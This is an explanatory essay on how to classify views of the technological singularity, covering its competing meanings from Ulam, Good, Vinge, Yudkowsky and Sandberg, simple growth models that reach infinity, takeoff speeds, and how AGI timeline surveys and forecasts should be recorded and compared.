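# How to classify views on the technological singularity

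## What is being sorted: claims, people and possible futures

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by technology, most likely through machines more intelligent than people. The name comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity at a point where it breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the function in this case is the rate of progress. Futurists (people who publicly form theories about society's long-run future, professionally or not) have argued about the idea for decades. They disagree about whether the break will come, when, how fast, and whether anyone should look forward to it. Many of them, and many of their critics, have tried to sort these opinions into schools, camps and quadrants.

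Views on the singularity are easy to misclassify. In 2008 the science writer John Horgan interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Horgan later admitted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview went poorly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the singularity. The mistake was understandable, since both men thought machines could overtake human intelligence and both had used the word "singularity." Nine years later the data scientist Cathy O'Neil sorted futurists into four quadrants in Boston Review and put both men among the believers. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), a skeptical paper, similarly lists Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as people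 who predict a singularity, though Bostrom thinks it could end the human race.

When Horgan asked Yudkowsky how his view differed from Kurzweil's, Yudkowsky gave eleven answers, several of them about the date. Kurzweil says 2045, based on the price of computing. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a thousand dollars will buy about 10²⁶ computations per second by the mid-2040s, roughly his estimate for all living human brains combined. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, as he assumes, one year's purchases will provide a billion times the human total. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of calculation cannot give a date. AI is a software problem, he told Horgan, and the threshold he cares about is the point where AI becomes able to improve itself strongly. Nobody has a graph of progress toward that point, so nobody knows whether it is near or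 far.

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky also disagree about speed. In October 2024 an interviewer asked Kurzweil whether self-improving AI would bring a sudden leap. He said it would not, that progress would be exponential, and that he belonged to the "slow school", according to the machine-made transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection on the website LifeArchitect. Yudkowsky has long argued that the change would be sudden and discontinuous, with one project's AI improving itself until it is far ahead of the rest of the world.

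As for the outcome, Kurzweil told an audience in Barcelona in March 2025 that he was optimistic overall. Yudkowsky had by then spent years saying that good outcomes are possible but will not happen by default. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a year later Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, were giving away copies and recruiting readers to the cause. The two men do not even agree on what a futurist is for. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, complained that Kurzweil put all his effort into predicting the event and none into steering it. (He was replying to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that helping people understand the singularity was a way of steering it.)

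The last of the eleven answers was that "Singularity" had become a suitcase word, with too many incompatible meanings packed into it, and that Yudkowsky, one of the two believers in the singularity, had stopped using it.

### The basic terms

A classifier needs seven terms, and needs to keep them apart.

*Singularity* is the loosest term. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, describes it as a hypothetical time when progress becomes extremely fast and radically changes the world, and adds that AI alignment researchers rarely use the word now. The term still matters because much of the older argument depends on it. Even a single author's meaning can change. Kurzweil has said that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, but in his 2024 and 2025 talks he says a millionfold by the same year.

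*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Forecasts are usually about AGI, but authors set the threshold differently, and sometimes one author uses more than one. Kurzweil forecasts AGI for 2029. On the radio program Science Friday in June 2024, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by then, which means holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's. Four months later, his prediction for 2029 was a machine at least as good as any human at anything humans do. A machine might meet the first standard years before the second.

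*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, whatever its design. The term lets people argue about consequences without first agreeing on what counts as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, linked the two ideas in a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), where he said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. That link is a prediction, not a matter of definition, because a collection of narrow systems might transform the economy without any AGI, and an AGI that cost too much to run might transform very little.

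*Superintelligence* means an intellect far beyond the best human minds, or beyond humanity combined, in nearly every field. The most extreme hopes and fears are about superintelligence rather than AI that matches humans. A person can expect AGI soon but doubt that anything much smarter will follow.

*Intelligence explosion* names a mechanism. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restates his thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one again, until the process had gone vastly beyond human intelligence. Yudkowsky explained the dispute to Horgan with a simple model. Suppose an AI makes an improvement of size δ to itself, and is then clever enough to find another of size *k*δ, then another of size *k*²δ, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the gains shrink and their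 total never passes δ/(1 − *k*), which is five times the first gain when *k* is 0.8. If *k* stays greater than 1, each gain is larger than the last, and when *k* is 1.2, the twentieth follow-up is about 38 times the original. A real *k* would presumably change along the way, which is why Yudkowsky requires it to stay above 1 for an extended stretch. The term is necessary because people can expect superintelligence to arise in another way, as Kurzweil does when he talks of humans merging with their machines.

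A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated threshold. It is best given as a probability for each year, because two people with identical beliefs could announce dates many years apart if they used different probability cutoffs. Most people quote the year by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of existing. Colbourn (2026), who wants a global treaty against superintelligence, argues that the headline date should be the year by which it has a 10 percent chance, which he put at 2026.

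*Takeoff* is the course of events from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful. A hard takeoff is sudden, and a soft one is gradual. A timeline doesn't show how long people will have to react once the machines arrive, and that may matter more than the date. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff would leave time to test slightly-below-human AIs and bring governments on board.

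People can agree about one of these ideas and disagree about another. AISafety.info notes that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, predicts a slow takeoff but also thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely". Sorting people by their view of the explosion would group him with Yudkowsky, while sorting them by takeoff speed would put the two in opposing groups.

### Three things one can sort

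The first decision is whether to sort claims, people or possible futures. Claims are true or false no matter who holds them. Yudkowsky's 2007 division of singularity talk into three schools sorts claims, although LessWrong, the forum he founded, lists a representative advocate for each school, which encourages readers to treat the division as a sorting of people. O'Neil's quadrants do sort people. A person holds many claims at once and also has a job, friends, investments and a past. *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, sorts possible futures. These are descriptions of how things might go, and nobody has to believe in them.

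All three are respectable things to sort. The trouble starts when someone sorts one of them and draws conclusions about another.

Horgan, for example, had described the singularity as an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy that distracts from climate change, war and inequality, and he asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people. Whether *k* is above or below 1 depends on algorithms and on what improvements there are to find. Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and some people will be escapists either way. Yudkowsky's answer seems right, but most readers cannot check the computer science and have to rely on testimony, and a witness's interests are a reason to trust the testimony less. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’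 Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, observes that tech executives are getting enormously rich while the public weighs apocalypse against redemption. That is a good reason to discount what executives say about AI, but it does not show that they are wrong.

The opposite mistake is to learn one of a person's claims and guess the rest. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, gives a 50 percent probability of catastrophe from AI in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. He puts only 10 percent on "foom", which is slang for a hard takeoff. Even if every hard takeoff ended in catastrophe, at least 40 of his 50 percentage points would have to come from futures without one. He also calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term. "Doomer" fairly describes his estimate of catastrophe, but it is a poor guide to his views on hard takeoff and technology.

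Scenarios cause a subtler confusion. The middle section of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a story about how disaster might happen, and a review on Astral Codex Ten notes their caveat that it is just an example and that nobody can know for sure. Finding one step of the story far-fetched doesn't refute the claim it illustrates. It is also a mistake to classify people as believers in the story, since describing a possible future doesn't mean expecting it. A government can plan for a flood without predicting one, and someone who gives one future a 30 percent chance and another 20 percent isn't predicting either.

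Mistaking a scenario for a forecast also distorts judgments of probability. Detail makes a story more convincing, even though two events can never be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Yudkowsky cited an experiment at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group of experts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations would then break down completely, while a separate group estimated the chance of the breakdown alone. The first group gave the higher figure. A story of ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before it, has about a 35 percent chance of coming true as told. Readers who enjoy a vivid scenario will tend to overestimate its probability, and critics who have refuted one of its steps will tend to think they have refuted more of it than they have.

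### What the sorting is for

Which unit to use depends on what one wants to find out.

Sorting claims can clear up a debate. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) does this for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so readers can investigate three questions instead of deciding whether they like the two writers. Sorting claims can also show that a disagreement is narrower than it seemed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Patel hosted Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil on his podcast, expecting a fight, and found that they agreed on far more than he had thought. They differed mainly on how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50, but both thought that either number was high enough to justify a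 serious plan.

Forecasting also requires claims, but they must include a threshold, a date and a probability. The Kokotajlo–Erdil proposition nearly qualifies, and in 2029 it should be possible to judge who was closer. Nobody could score Hassabis's remark that in ten years people will realize they were standing in the "foothills of the singularity", although a listener can learn a good deal about his mood from it.

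A planner, by contrast, sorts possible futures, and may include an unlikely one if it would require different preparations. For example, the slow takeoff in the *Astral Codex Ten* post allows time for testing and politics, but it also leaves the outcome to economic and political competition among many actors, so a plan built around one careful laboratory would be of little use. An agency might want plans for both slow and sudden takeoffs without deciding which to expect.

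People are the right unit for studying a movement. O'Neil wanted to understand futurists' motivations and backgrounds, "however unscientifically", because she foresaw a political struggle over whose story of the future would win. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, uses the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of ideologies that runs from transhumanism to longtermism. Torres's *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) describes plans for an institute to oppose these ideologies and influence new members of Congress. Such work can't sensibly set aside money, friendships and influence, since they are its subject. Its findings concern who holds power and why they talk as they do, not whether a machine can improve itself past human level.

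Comparing positions like Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's mostly means sorting claims, and requires asking five questions of each writer. The order of the questions matters because each answer usually determines what the next question is about.

1. Which singularity, if any, does the writer mean?
2. Does the writer expect it, or some other stated threshold such as AGI, and by when?
3. How fast will the change come after that, and how smoothly?
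4. Will it be good or bad for people?
5. What should anyone do about it?

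## Deciding which meaning of "singularity" a writer uses

The first question is which meaning of "singularity" a writer uses. Few writers specify one, but this question is the easiest to skip because using the term makes it seem that they have. A classifier who picks the wrong meaning will also misread when the writer expects the singularity and what they hope it will bring.

### From Ulam to Vinge

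Histories of the word usually start with *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about how technology was advancing faster and faster, apparently toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. The line is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and he didn't record who said what, though people often credit it to von Neumann. It comes right after a remark that is von Neumann's own, a worry that people might one day lose interest in science. The passage doesn't mention intelligent machines.

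The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good described the mechanism in 1959, some years before he called it an "intelligence explosion". He used that name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. There he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he thought an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

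Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. This intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He quoted Good's line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell us how to control it. Yudkowsky and others leave out that condition when they quote the line.

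Vinge's essay uses the word in at least three ways. One is a point where "our models must be discarded", which is a claim about prediction. Another is superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity, though he thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Later in the essay, the essence is an "intellectual runaway". Any of these could happen without the others. A superhuman machine might arrive and then fail to improve itself, or it might improve itself in ways that people could foresee quite well.

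### Yudkowsky's three schools, and a fourth

Yudkowsky tried to sort out the confusion in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog by dividing singularity talk into three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a more ambitious "strong claim".

- **Accelerating change.** The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so people who expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes will expect too little. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which let us predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive, AI included. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates, along with Alvin Toffler, whose name he followed with a question mark.
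- **Event horizon.** Human brains have produced all progress so far. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that this will make the future different in kind, far weirder than most science fiction. According to the strong claim, nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart, just as nobody can tell where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing at its level. The future after that point is therefore absolutely unpredictable. The advocate is Vinge.
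- **Intelligence explosion.** Intelligence is the source of technology, so the core claim is that technology which improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits. The advocates are Good and Yudkowsky.

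The three core claims support each other. If technology is accelerating, machines smarter than humans will arrive sooner than most people expect. Once they exist, they can help build their successors, and a world they are rebuilding is likely to be very strange.

The strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to make predictions about 2099. Suppose AI passes human intelligence before then, so that the chip designers are smarter than we are. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, we can't predict what they will do, including whether they will keep making chips at the old pace. If the strong explosion claim is true, they will work much faster than human engineers did, and the extended curve will be far too low. These two claims also conflict with each other, although Yudkowsky didn't spell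 this out. The explosion claim is a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear, and nobody can make such a prediction if the event-horizon claim is true.

Kurzweil extends his curve for the price of computing to 2045, sixteen years past his date for AGI. Vinge also relied on the trend in computer hardware, but only to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive. Anyone classifying a writer's view should therefore check where the writer's trend line stops.

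Yudkowsky also complained about a fourth meaning, which he called apocalyptism: the idea that some crazy nerds believe something huge but unspecified is about to happen. He blamed people who read a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity, miss all three theses, and conclude that it is a religion for geeks. Apocalyptism describes believers rather than technology, so a critic who attacks it hasn't disagreed with Kurzweil, Vinge or Good.

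Yudkowsky also thought that a school needs premises and a conclusion, not just a definition. His example of a failure was an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, which defined the singularity as the inflection point when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what makes that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what follows from it. These are fair questions, but someone defending the definition can answer them by arguing that there are only so many useful facts to discover and that each discovery makes the next one harder, so progress must eventually slow. That argument contradicts the strong claims of at least two of the schools.

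### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a finer division. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, names people who held them, and matches the meanings to mathematical models of growth. The last column gives some of these models.

| Meaning | Claim | Proponents | Growth models |
|---|---|---|---|
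| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart | Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Flake | Endogenous growth, in which an economy generates its own technical progress |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky | None |
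| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than humans | Singularity Institute (MIRI's old name) | Linear takeover |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge | Hamacher's model of unstable prices |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organization | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | Metasystem transition, in which separate systems merge into a larger one |
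| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until there is a crisis | Sornette, West | City growth |
| H. Inflection point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up | Extropian FAQ, Modis | Logistic growth |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time | Few, if any | Endogenous growth with increasing returns |

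Each of Yudkowsky's schools combines two of these meanings. Accelerating change combines a pattern (A) with one explanation of it (B). The event horizon combines a world that is different in kind (F) with a world nobody can predict (E), though a new form of society might be quite predictable. The intelligence explosion combines the feedback loop (C) with the superintelligence it is supposed to produce (D). None of the schools includes meanings G, H or I.

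The difference between C and D matters most for classifying current writers, as the linear takeover model shows. In this model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, as *a* + *bt*, without any machine improving itself. The machines start so far below us that their progress is hard to notice, then cross the fairly narrow human range and keep going. Someone who expects this believes in superintelligence but not in an intelligence explosion.

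Sandberg added two further distinctions that apply to any of the nine. A singularity may be local, with one system or small group gaining great capabilities, or global, with the whole economy taking part. It may also be fast or slow, occurring on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human life, or history. He also noticed that some writers care about a single event and others about a long trend, which adds to the confusion.

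The blank in row C is surprising, since the intelligence explosion is the meaning that most alarms people. Sandberg did discuss equations by the roboticist Hans Moravec, based on an argument of Vinge's that Sandberg considered a restatement of Good's. But the quantity that grows in them is knowledge, and Sandberg classified them under A, B and I. Yudkowsky quotes Sandberg's admission that there was a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Economists have since modeled AI that does AI research, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a common approach measures the AI's computational efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many researchers, but none of them is any smarter, so this is an explosion of labor and belongs closer to B.

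The nine meanings also require different evidence. Sandberg thought that historical data on growth probably could neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because those theories don't assume that the singularity results from a process already under way. A chart of accelerating progress is therefore evidence for A (accelerating change), but a flaw in the chart does little to weaken the case for C (an intelligence explosion).

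Even for A, the data can be hard to interpret. The physicist Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points from various sources, fitted an S-curve to them, and concluded that we are about halfway through the universe's growth in complexity (H). Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade (A). The economist Robin Hanson used estimates of world production over two million years and found three periods of steady exponential growth (F). These were hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The shift from each period to the next was rapid, and if those shifts count as singularities, at least two have already happened.

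### How growth could reach infinity

Because the word comes from mathematics, critics sometimes assume that a technological singularity must involve an infinite quantity. Whether a quantity becomes infinite in a growth model depends on how much its growth speeds up as it gets larger.

Suppose that a quantity *x*, such as the stock of knowledge, grows in proportion to its size:

dx/dt = a·x

This is exponential growth. If *a* is 0.03 per year, *x* doubles about every 23 years. After 333 years it is about 22,000 times its original size but still finite, as it is on every later date.

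Now suppose that growth is slightly more than proportional, because a larger stock of knowledge makes each researcher more productive:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε), with ε greater than 0

Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating from a starting value x₀ gives

1/x₀^ε − 1/x^ε = a·ε·t

As *x* grows without limit, the second term on the left shrinks to zero. The left side then equals 1/x₀^ε, so *x* becomes infinite at a definite date:

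t = 1/(a·ε·x₀^ε)

With x₀ = 1 and a = 0.03 again, the date is about 33 years away if ε is 1. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 33 years because each takes half as long as the one before. If ε is 0.1, the date is about 333 years away. The first doubling takes 22.3 years, hardly less than in the exponential case, and each later doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before. With only a few decades of noisy data, it would be hard to tell this curve from the exponential. After a century *x* has grown 35-fold, against 20-fold for the exponential, and after three centuries it has grown ten-billion-fold, against about 8,000-fold.

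In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) considered the most solid finding from all the models to be that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. But growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. If dx/dt = x·log x, for example, *x* grows as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. Kurzweil's model also grows faster than an exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Sandberg pointed out that the lack of an infinity in Kurzweil's model depends on the questionable assumption that the resources available for computing grow at a steady exponential rate regardless of how knowledge grows. If more knowledge also brought in more resources, the model would reach infinity in a finite time.

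The equations treat growth as continuous, but people design, build and test machines in steps. In a simple example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the lengths of all the steps add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit. If every step takes at least some minimum time, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains. There is very probably such a minimum, since training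 a model and manufacturing a chip both take time.

That is one reason almost nobody takes the infinity literally. The only possible exception Sandberg named was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory has infinite information at the end of a collapsing universe. Everyone else treats the infinity as a sign that the model will stop working before that date. Physicists treat the infinities in the equations for gravity the same way, and they still accept that gravity is real.

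World population is the best example. Several researchers fitted it to the curve N = C/(T − t), which becomes infinite in the year T. The fit was good until about 1970, when population growth fell below the curve. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) noted that falling fertility was breaking the trend long before its singularity in 2026. The population in 2026 is around eight billion. The curve described centuries of growth fairly well, and its singularity correctly implied that such growth couldn't continue, but it didn't indicate that smaller families would be the cause.

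*The Singularity is Nonsense* calls growth to infinity ridiculous and observes that practically no futurists support the idea. Both points seem right, so an argument against infinite growth refutes almost no futurist's view. This is a reason to find a better word than "singularity".

### Scoring the schools against events

Some of the old claims had dates, which makes them easy to check. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and none was built. Vinge's predicted period runs until 2030. We can learn little about the mechanism from either date, since Good could have been wrong about when people would build the machine but right about what it would do.

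At least fifteen years after Yudkowsky's essay, a LessWrong contributor tried to score the schools, adding a "no singularity" school with two versions. In the happier one, birth rates fall, growth fades, and the world stays rich and stops changing. In the grimmer one, technology stalls and population eventually outruns the economy. The contributor concluded that accelerating change and the event horizon had done best, that the intelligence explosion was "interestingly wrong", and that the "no singularity" school had lost. The contributor argued that AI victories at Go had attracted enough private money to end the old cycle of AI booms and busts, and that larger models were steadily gaining abilities, without a threshold crossed in one task setting off a runaway in all of them. The contributor also argued that any sudden explosion would be limited by Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that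 an ordinary computer must use to erase a bit of information.

The commenters objected. One said a retrospective made no sense because no singularity had happened. Another thought the physical limits were far too loose to matter, since they might allow computers many orders of magnitude more powerful, and an explosion that took a week instead of a day would still be an explosion. Others noted that the rate at which models improve with more computing depends on the training method, and a self-improving AI might find a better one. The author then explained that AI was on the early part of an exponential curve, and would change the world enough to deserve the word "singularity" in 50 to 100 years. This forecast is a much more modest claim than that the singularity is already here.

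The objection about timing is the strongest. Good argues only that an explosion follows if a machine surpasses us at designing machines. An advocate of the explosion could also expect steady progress before that point. The event horizon got its high mark mostly from an analogy, that chimpanzees can't understand what humans do, and the analogy was just as good in 2007. Of the three schools, only accelerating change makes strong claims about the years before superhuman AI, so it is the only one that evidence from those years could really support or undermine.

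The "no singularity" school shows that Yudkowsky's scheme has no place for skeptics, but it isn't another meaning of "singularity". It is an answer to the second question, and the classifier has to know which meaning the skeptic rejects. A skeptic might, for example, reject the intelligence explosion but accept accelerating change.

### A test for coding a text

A good way to tell what a writer means by "singularity" is to ask which statement would have to be false for the writer to give up their claim about it.

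If computing stopped getting cheaper, Kurzweil would lose the basis for his date, but Yudkowsky's claim would lose very little support. Yudkowsky's claim would fail if the *k* in his model stayed below 1 because each further gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would then accomplish only slightly more than one. Kurzweil is therefore classed as A and Yudkowsky as C. Ulam's sentence is classed as both A and F because it depends on accelerating progress and on an end to human affairs as we know them.

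Vinge is harder to classify, but he applied the test to himself by imagining a future in which the singularity fails to happen. In that future, hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off because nobody can automate its design, and no machine ever "wakes up". It lacks superhuman intelligence and the runaway that follows, so the test makes him a D and a C. Yudkowsky and Sandberg both put him under unpredictability. He did write of an "opaque wall across the future", but he also spent the last part of his essay describing the minds on the other side, which would copy and merge pieces of themselves and communicate at enormous speed. If some of those predictions turned out to be correct, he would hardly have concluded that no singularity had occurred.

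When several sentences pass the test, the classifier should record a letter for each, then note whether the change is local or global and on what timescale, if the writer says. When no sentence passes, as with Hassabis's remark about the foothills of the singularity, the classifier should record "unspecified".

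## Recording whether and when advanced AI is expected

After establishing what a writer means by "singularity", a classifier can record whether the writer expects it, or another threshold such as AGI, and by when. Many schemes record only whether the writer believes in the singularity. O'Neil's quadrants, for example, separate believers from everyone else.

The label "skeptic" can cover several different views. Some skeptics think AGI is impossible. Others think people will build it, but not for a century or more. Still others think it could arrive soon, but not from anything like today's systems. These groups would give a government very different advice. Believers vary just as widely, and some think AGI already exists.

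In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers separate questions about what AGI would require and when they expected it. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it learned in training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that four researchers (3.9 percent) thought AGI was impossible and 54 (52.4 percent) thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since the groups of 54 and 68 total 122 in a sample of 103, at least 19 researchers held both opinions. The sample is too small to show what the field thinks, but classifying everyone who thought AGI needed a breakthrough as not expecting it soon would misclassify at least 19 of these researchers.

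Someone can truthfully tell an interviewer that current methods almost certainly won't work and still give AGI by 2040 nearly one chance in three. Suppose they think a breakthrough by 2040 has a 60 percent chance, and that AGI by 2040 has a 50 percent chance if the breakthrough comes and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. Their total probability of AGI by 2040 is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32 percent.

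A better record has three parts: the threshold in the writer's own words, the probability that anyone ever reaches it, and a distribution over dates if someone does. "Impossible" is then recorded as a probability near zero, and "distant" as a high probability with late dates. "Not by present methods" goes in a note because it doesn't determine the probability or the dates. If the writer gives no probability, the classifier should leave the space empty rather than guess.

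The distribution matters because two people can have similar medians and very different expectations. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project forecast when AI would take over coding at the leading AI company. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, just over two years later. The dates by which they thought it 10 percent likely were only five months apart. But Kokotajlo was 90 percent sure it would happen by April 2030, and Lifland did not reach 90 percent until October 2070. The medians alone would not show that Lifland takes seriously the possibility that something will hold AI up for decades, while Kokotajlo mostly doesn't.

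### Naming the threshold

Lifland and colleagues call their threshold the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This standard is narrow because an automated coder need not be able to argue a lawsuit or choose a good research question.

Their simplest model is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift that would mark an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so the model predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

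The starting value is the weak point. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April, but they may be overstating how much their own product helps. With the rest of Kokotajlo's figures unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029.

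AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main AI venues about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Its newest survey dates from December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2042. About one in ten of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

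The survey also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2098, which is 56 years later than the answer for HLMI. But the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks (HLMI), because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Individual participants may not have contradicted themselves, since AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people. Still, quoting only one of the dates can make AI researchers seem to expect full automation in 18 years or in 74.

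In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to economic deployment, which they think full automation requires in addition to capability. The survey question's wording doesn't support this, because the question is only about whether someone *could* build the machines. Portfolio notes that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large.

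A classifier should record a source's definition of "HLMI" as well as the label, because definitions differ. Sarma and colleagues define it in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and elsewhere as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower standard taken from an older survey. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the label for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work. Its forecasters' median was 2030.

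The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a more detailed threshold for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's respondents, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies, policy experts, and "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median date if that happens.

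This threshold is easier to meet than AI Impacts' HLMI in that it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, but harder in that it requires performance at the 90th percentile. The panel answered 16 months after AI Impacts' respondents, following a period of rapid progress, and still gave a later date, which definitions probably can't fully explain. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from definitions, but that people with similar training and the same data still disagree substantially once the definition is fixed.

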